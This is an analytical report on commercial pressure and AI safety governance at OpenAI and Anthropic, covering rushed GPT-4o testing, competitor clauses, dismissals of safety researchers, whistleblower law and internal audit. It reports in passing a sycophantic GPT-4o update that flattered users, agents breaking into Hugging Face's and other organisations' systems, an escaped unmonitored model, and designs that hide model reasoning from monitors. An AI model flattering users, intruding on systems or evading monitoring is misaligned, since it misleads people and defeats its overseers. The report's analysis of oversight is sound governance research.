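Commercial pressure can affect safety decisions through launch dates, product usage metrics, the allocation of chips and staff, and rules that loosen when a rival moves first. Timing alone is weak evidence for any of these, because developers launch so often that almost every safety decision falls near some commercial event. An account from someone involved, or a company document that gives a commercial reason, is much better evidence.

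### GPT-4o's launch date

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. It chose the date to take attention away from Google, according to sources quoted in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). One source said the safety teams had nine days to test the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had delayed some earlier launches for safety teams over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she said the date couldn't change.

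*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the tests lasted one week (the Sun Journal reprinted the article). One source complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A representative of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

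OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. It also told Kahn and colleagues that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That claim is hard to reconcile with the refusal to give the testers more time, unless Murati thought they didn't need it.

OpenAI had a fallback plan. In April, the preparedness representative and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would keep its launch date but release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible, but it depended on the tests finding any problem before the launch. According to Kahn and colleagues, the team had not finished or verified all of the tests by then, and OpenAI relied on a preliminary assessment that the model was safe.

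After GPT-4o launched, a safety researcher told colleagues that the model might present a "high" risk of persuasion. OpenAI's rules at the time would have barred it from releasing a model with that level of risk. The company blamed a flaw in the later tests and kept its "medium" rating. It may have been right about the flaw, but with a few more weeks its staff could have settled the question before the release.

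Competition probably shortened GPT-4o's tests. Two news organisations described the rush, and an OpenAI representative partly confirmed it. There is much less evidence that the rush made the model more dangerous, and even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future.

The problem may predate GPT-4o. William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that in September 2024 Sam Altman pushed to release o1 quickly, largely to impress potential investors, while OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 wasn't ready, and the group that normally makes a model's answers safer and more helpful before launch was still working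 on it weeks after launch.

Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, of the board's safety committee, replied that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely. Some of the staff's objections were about the model's inconsistent performance, which is a matter of quality as much as safety. The claim about Altman's motive comes from a single anonymous source, so it is weaker evidence than the account of GPT-4o.

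### The update that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model with scores that combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

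The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

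OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The company doesn't say who decided to launch it. ISPR's *Perils of presence*, a reposted press analysis, concluded that OpenAI had overridden its expert testers. That is fair, although the testers' warning was vague and they had no rule to support it. The tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

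OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people who used the new version in the A/B test were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. A preference for an answer may show that the answer is good, but a company also needs daily return visits to sell subscriptions or advertising. In this episode, a measure with commercial value therefore outweighed expert judgment. This doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI recognised a danger and put revenue first, since nobody had yet clearly identified the danger.

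Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to try some updates first on users who volunteer. These changes give testers' concerns a much better chance of stopping an update, but whoever decides whether those concerns are serious enough will also see the usage figures.

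### Usage targets and "adult mode"

OpenAI continued to set usage goals. *The New York Times* reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff of intense competition and told them that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Such a target can conflict with safety without requiring anyone to weaken a safeguard, because some safeguards work by reducing use, for example by encouraging a user who has talked to the chatbot all night to stop. A manager responsible for the target has a reason to ask for fewer of these interruptions, and the request can sound like ordinary product design. The memo is good evidence of pressure, but showing that the pressure had an effect would require a record of a changed safeguard.

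The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He presented this as treating adults like adults, but the feature could also attract paying subscribers. OpenAI then postponed it. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired a policy executive who had opposed the plan. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and gave another reason, which she disputed. Her dismissal came soon after her opposition, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other.

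In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The feature's potential revenue was not enough for OpenAI to go ahead with it.

### Chips, staff and fixed costs

OpenAI's Superalignment team had to request chips, and Fortune's sources say it often didn't get them. The monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 doesn't depend on such requests. Constantin reports that since 7 August, OpenAI has also applied this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

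The monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing each job needs, so with a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can do about 17% less of the monitored work. Because the monitoring covers Astra's everyday tool use as well as its training, the cost grows as people use the model more, whereas a test before launch is a single expense. For comparison, the outside evaluators for GPT-4o cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

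This is the best public evidence that a developer will give up a lot of capacity for safety. OpenAI did so only after the break-in at Hugging Face. But it said it hadn't monitored the escaped model because it had misjudged the model, so the delay doesn't show that the company had been saving money.

None of the five large developers appears to publish the share of its computing power or payroll that goes to safety. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. A minimum would help when a launch and a safety project need the same staff. But it would be easy to meet on paper, because a company could count work that makes its chatbot more reliable as both safety and product development.

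A developer's debts and contracts can also make caution harder to afford, because the payments would still be due during a pause. A News reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances, because its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

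Anthropic currently has enough money to cover a delay of several months. The blogger thezvi read the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand, and the share sale and private placements together came to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its data-centre commitments are a bigger problem over several years, because it has promised to pay for capacity that it can fill only with much higher sales.

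### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. It must also share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

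The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a rival's model and get instructions for a weapon, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give the same instructions, and it may send its customers to a less careful company.

This reasoning works much better for misuse than for a model that escapes its developer's control. A terrorist needs only one source of instructions, so a second source may add little danger, but the risks of escape add up. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by escaping, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 2%. The rival's carelessness doesn't reduce OpenAI's 1%. OpenAI's clause applies to a whole "capability area" and doesn't distinguish misuse from escape, though an honest assessment of the overall risk should.

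The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also sets a minimum that moves with the rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a similar model with safeguards that scored 40, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 41. If another company released one at 10, the minimum would fall again. OpenAI included the condition to avoid "a race to the bottom", but it mainly guarantees that OpenAI won't be last. Any stricter limit has to come from the judgment about overall risk, on which the chief executive has the final say under the framework.

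A passage less conspicuous than the competitor clause may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected a decision, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without anyone formally using the competitor clause.

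The clause is clear evidence that OpenAI planned for competition to affect its standards, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has used it to adjust its requirements or release a model. Its public changes in the summer of 2026 made its requirements stricter.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause if it couldn't keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of *TIME*'s reporting, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The company now plans to delay only if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

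Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. In its policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company argues that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also complained that governments now favoured competitiveness over safety, according to Firstpost.

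Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because such a finding could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Removing that penalty should make its evaluators' conclusions more candid, but it also means that a bad finding has fewer consequences.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also thought an actual pause would have shown governments that the company was serious. They feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitment without the new public reports that came with it. They argued that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should press harder for laws that slow everyone. According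 to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small rationalisations add up.

Williams and Freund ended up more positive. The old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and said it would try to match any rival's better ones at a comparable cost. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This check is stronger than OpenAI's because the chief executive can't decide alone.

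The weak point in Anthropic's argument is that every developer can use it at once. Each can say that its rivals are less careful and would take the lead if it paused, and all can then continue at a level of risk that none would accept alone. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' help. They may be right, but a company that relies on this argument should be able to say what evidence would persuade it to stop anyway.

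This is the clearest case of competition changing a safety rule, because Anthropic stated its reason. It is harder to show that the change has affected any particular release. There is much less support for a second explanation, that Anthropic gave in to the Pentagon. Engadget noted that the two were in a dispute over military use of Claude when the new policy came out. But Painter had reviewed an early draft, so Anthropic had been working on the policy for some time, and the old pause commitment had little to do with what the military wanted.

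On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety, which sounds very much like the commitment the company had dropped nine months earlier. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research. If a safety problem ever delays that work, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping the promise and following its business plan.

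### When safety pays

Commercial pressure can also favour caution. Anthropic told investors that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results, and that people harmed by its models could sue it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence of such pressure. But Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so it could lose a lot of money if even a few customers' security departments became worried. At OpenAI, a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents has already led to halted training and a lawsuit by California.

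A company's financial incentive to prevent accidents is weaker than it should be, because the company bears only part of the cost of an accident. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and prevents a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company $2 billion and its rivals another $4 billion. The safeguard would save the industry $600 million on average, but a company concerned only with profit would leave it out, because its own share of the savings would be only $200 million.

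Developers have nevertheless accepted some losses. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, because of its own researchers' findings, which is good evidence that revenue doesn't always take priority.

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August are harder to interpret. Leaders of both companies had signed a letter asking for government help to build a way of slowing AI development if needed, and some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of the letter, Fortune (2026) reported. But both companies had also just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. This gave them an urgent practical reason to pause, and they might well have done so without the letter.

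## What happens to safety staff who disagree?

A safety researcher whose objection is overruled to meet a launch date can drop the matter or pursue it by continuing to argue internally, going to a committee or the board, using an anonymous channel, speaking publicly, contacting a regulator or resigning. The personal consequences tend to get more serious in roughly that order, although the law protects people who report to a regulator much better than people who post publicly.

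### Six ways to object

Staff who argue internally risk little except goodwill, but they often have to persuade the people who made the decision. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

A researcher can bypass those executives and appeal to a committee or the board, which may have the power to stop a launch, but managers may resent it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the board a memo about weak security, and OpenAI fired him in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with three outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts first. OpenAI denied that his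 security concerns led to his dismissal.

Anonymous channels are supposed to remove that risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report suspected breaches of its safety rules anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline. But if only four people have seen a test result, a manager who hears a complaint about it has a one-in-four chance of guessing who complained.

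Employees take less risk when they speak publicly as a group. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the frontier developers, according to thezvi. An employee who posts alone takes a much greater risk, especially if the post draws on confidential information.

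A regulator can demand documents and keep the employee's name out of the news. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But a dangerous decision may not break any law, in which case the regulator has little to enforce.

An employee who resigns loses their salary, any shares they haven't yet earned and their access to the models. The company loses an internal critic, and what that person knows about its models soon goes out of date.

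### Interviews with technology workers

A 2023 interview study helps explain why people hesitate to raise concerns. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers whose jobs involved bringing ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and couldn't easily express their concerns in the metrics that managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising an issue therefore became a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised backgrounds.

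*It's about power*, a broader study by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers on five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even those in relatively strong positions often couldn't resolve their concerns, and people with precarious finances or immigration status had more to lose by trying. The study concluded that training engineers to spot ethical problems would not be enough, and that they needed more collective power to act on those problems.

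Neither study focused on safety researchers at frontier developers, who are better paid and can usually find another job. Both samples were small or self-selected, so they can't show how often companies punish dissent. But OpenAI's safety staff have been through launches and reorganisations like those Ali and colleagues describe, and the July letter is an example of the collective action that Widder and colleagues recommended.

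### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

After *Vox* revealed the agreements, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the equity provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, dropped the provision, and released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual. Documents with Altman's signature later surfaced. Todor Markov, a former researcher, said in an affidavit that the episode convinced him Altman had lied to employees, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled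 them*. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the provision, but as chief executive he was responsible for what he signed.

The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. An employee who saw a 10% chance of losing $2 million by speaking out faced an expected loss of $200,000. The employee also could not warn colleagues about the agreement without breaking it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other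 channels had failed.

That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed, though the signatories said employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Their request for a route to an independent organisation was easier to grant, and clear rules for using it might have prevented much of the dispute at OpenAI two years later.

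### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper on preserving models' written reasoning so that people can monitor it. Balesni had talked to a board member and a senior executive about his proposal against designs that hide that reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety work can catch up.

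On 1 September, The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see messages exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

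Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, was also working on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR, so Korbak's job required him to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak messaged him about the investigation. OpenAI later suspected Greenblatt of leaking, but he denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

The table compares the two accounts. OpenAI has not published its reasons for each dismissal, so its reasons appear in the table as the researchers reported them.

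| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal wasn't approved, but its use wasn't the only reason for the firings |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and used disappearing messages | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group |
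| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The company had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI denied retaliating. In a 9 October note reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the company had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* also reports OpenAI's claim that they broke its policies more than once. OpenAI said it usually kept employment matters private and would not continue the argument in public.

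The three researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express. They denied leaking to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their communication with outsiders with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside evaluators as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, let its researchers talk openly with others in the field, and set clear rules on working with outside organisations.

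OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR and Redwood, but it later disclosed a pilot with both, so it has not done that.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the dismissals were retaliatory. The company hasn't disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or what the additional breach was. All three say they never got a written explanation. The case against Wang is especially unclear, because if her access to the mailbox was not a problem, OpenAI must have objected to something else she did. It is also unclear who leaked to The Information and whether the board reviewed the firings.

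The researchers' account is plausible because all three were prominent internal critics, and Aschenbrenner's dismissal also followed criticism and involved sharing material with outsiders. But OpenAI had an interest in protecting its model designs, and disappearing messages on an unapproved app would make any leak harder to investigate. Before his dismissal, Korbak had also posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

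OpenAI could settle part of the question by comparing the three with colleagues who used Signal for similar work. If those colleagues kept their jobs, and the main difference was that they had criticised the company less, that would be good evidence of retaliation. An independent investigator could make the comparison confidentially, without publishing anyone's employment record.

The fear Korbak described among his former colleagues is understandable whichever account is true. They know that OpenAI fired three people who had raised concerns, two of them after dealings with outside researchers, but they don't know exactly what to avoid. A cautious employee will probably stop talking to outside researchers, even about subjects OpenAI would allow.

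### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

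Coxon's three years were divided between Anthropic and OpenAI, although the headline refers to three years "at the lab". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned OpenAI shares. Because he gave up the Anthropic shares, it is hard to dismiss his warning as a way of promoting Anthropic.

Coxon told Mills he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He did not accuse it of a particular lapse, so although his resignation is good evidence of how worried he was, it is weak evidence of misconduct there.

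Four days later, Dario Amodei called for slower development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access. Altman matched that commitment the same day. Senator Bernie Sanders had already promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's posts probably made all of this more urgent, but they can't be the only cause. The July letter had already called for a slowdown, and Anthropic disclosed another unauthorised intrusion by Claude the day after Coxon resigned. Coxon also said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him.

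His case suggests that an employee can have a large public effect without disclosing a secret. That effect may be hard to repeat, because few resignations attract that much attention and most employees have more unvested shares to lose.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most product managers and economists. Developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so, when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

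The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise as too high. The second ground partly compensates for this, because the act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee can report a breach of a framework without showing that it would cause a disaster.

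Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person doesn't receive it. A board can therefore hear about a problem that the chief executive has left out of a briefing, though if reports are shared only quarterly, it could hear long after the launch.

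Federal law separately protects staff at listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, this could help a researcher there who believes the company has misled investors about safety.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees. It would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. An employee whose company retaliated could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026).

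According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating the defence bill by early November, after a procedural vote failed in July. If Congress passes neither measure before the new session begins in January 2027, their supporters will have to start again.

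A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could replace state safety laws such as California's with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of its sponsors is now rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear how either version would affect SB 53's employee protections.

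### Sharing confidential information with an evaluator

SB 53 probably doesn't protect an employee who gives confidential information to METR. METR is not a government authority, and its researchers are neither the employee's superiors nor other covered employees. A lawyer could argue that an evaluator becomes part of a developer's internal process when the developer asks it to investigate an incident, but this would be hard to argue even for a researcher who worked in the company's offices, because the act refers to a covered "employee".

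SB 53 could still protect Korbak's internal warnings. He had told colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, and his role in the Hugging Face investigation probably made him a covered employee. If he could show that his warnings met the act's standard and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI would then have to defend itself with its claim about unapproved messages, and a judge could ask to see the details it has kept private.

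It is unclear whether the warnings met that standard. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but Korbak would still have to connect less readable reasoning to a specific danger of mass casualties or very large losses. Wang would face an additional problem, because campaigning for slower development may not make her a covered employee.

Grassley's bill would make the danger easier to establish, but it might not protect employees who report it to an embedded evaluator. LegisLetter lists Congress, the Justice Department and a worker's own boss as the recipients to whom reports are protected. An evaluator could perhaps count as someone working for the company with authority to investigate, but employees could not rely on that unless Congress said so.

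For now, a researcher with confidential evidence is safer taking it to the attorney general than to an evaluator. Federal trade secrets law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator may understand the evidence better than an official or a lawyer, but an employee needs the company's written permission to share it, specifying what they may disclose and through which channel.

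## Which governance structures are recommended or required, and do they work?

Large banks have internal auditors who look for hidden dangers and report them to the board without going through the chief executive, so the directors don't have to depend on a worried employee to tell them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, thinks AI developers should do the same, and a European code of practice now includes a similar measure. Banks with stronger risk controls did better in the 2008 financial crisis, but there is no comparable evidence yet from an AI developer.

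### The three lines model

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) adapted a model common in finance and aviation. The model divides risk work among three groups, called lines. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks day to day. Specialists, usually led by a chief risk officer, help those people and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board of directors.

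In Schuett's version, the researcher who leads a project is responsible for its risks, and one senior executive, such as the chief scientist, is responsible for all the projects. He advises against dividing that final responsibility between executives because this can dilute it. Lawyers who only write legal opinions are specialist advisers, but those who have to make sure the company obeys the law share responsibility for the risk.

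The table applies the model to the two stand-alone developers, using the arrangements they have made public.

| Role | Schuett's proposal | Closest match at OpenAI | Closest match at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take and manage the risk (first line) | Research and product managers | Mark Chen's research division and Greg Brockman's applied division | Research and product leaders |
| Help and challenge them (second line) | Chief risk officer, with risk and legal teams | Evaluators, the Safety Advisory Group and the legal department | Responsible Scaling Officer and evaluators |
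| Check both and report to the board (third line) | Internal audit | None publicly known for safety | None publicly known for safety; outside experts review some Risk Reports |

The challengers at OpenAI are in a weak position because its evaluators report through Mia Glaese to Chen, whose division trains the models. Under Anthropic's 2025 procedure, the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the decision to deploy a model, so he was partly checking his own decisions. Schuett doubts that technical safety, ethics and policy teams suit the challenger's role, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

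Google, Microsoft and Meta already have internal auditors. In 2022 Schuett thought such teams often neglected AI's risks to society, and he suggested assigning at least one auditor to those risks. Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require an internal audit function, so Anthropic's stock market listing doesn't guarantee that it has one.

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines of defence model. But Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the model reduces risk, and it failed to prevent several past scandals and crises. Its defenders can say that the organisations involved applied it badly, which may be true but makes the model hard to test.

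A common criticism of the three-lines model is that it gives people a false sense of security. Suppose each line misses one serious problem in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than one problem in 100 gets past all three. But if the challengers and auditors rely entirely on reports from the people who built the AI system, they miss every problem those reports leave out, and the company still misses at least one in five. The second and third lines therefore add little unless they can gather their own information.

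### What an internal auditor would do

Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes internal audit as a remedy. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how much risk the company is taking. Schuett cites Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal as a cautionary example, but admits that it is hard to tell whether an auditor would have changed anything.

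Auditors could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. Because a pause is expensive, the people applying the framework have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they may comply only superficially. Schuett proposes that auditors attend these people's meetings, interview them and read the documents. Auditors could also ask why evaluators ran some tests and not others, and challenge generous interpretations of the results.

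An employee could also take a complaint to an auditor. The auditor works for the company, so the employee can share confidential material without sending it outside. The auditor reports to the board, so a research manager can't simply suppress the complaint. This would help an employee who has evidence of a danger but can't safely give it to an outside evaluator under current law.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what auditors might examine. Auditing the model itself, including tests of its dangerous capabilities, gives the most direct evidence of danger. However, it requires scarce experts, can delay a launch, and produces results that go out of date quickly. Auditing the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and monitoring, is cheaper and causes less delay. Auditing governance costs the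 least, and its results stay valid the longest. It covers release decisions, how staff raise concerns, and the controls on overriding a safety decision.

An audit of systems might have caught OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. An auditor could have asked for a list of unmonitored models and the name of whoever approved each exemption, without needing a better estimate of the model's abilities than OpenAI had. Seven months before the break-in, Gomez and colleagues had warned that outside checks on developers largely missed the risks of using frontier models internally before release.

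Without delaying a launch, a governance auditor could read the Safety Advisory Group's records and interview a few of its members to count how often the chief executive rejects the group's advice.

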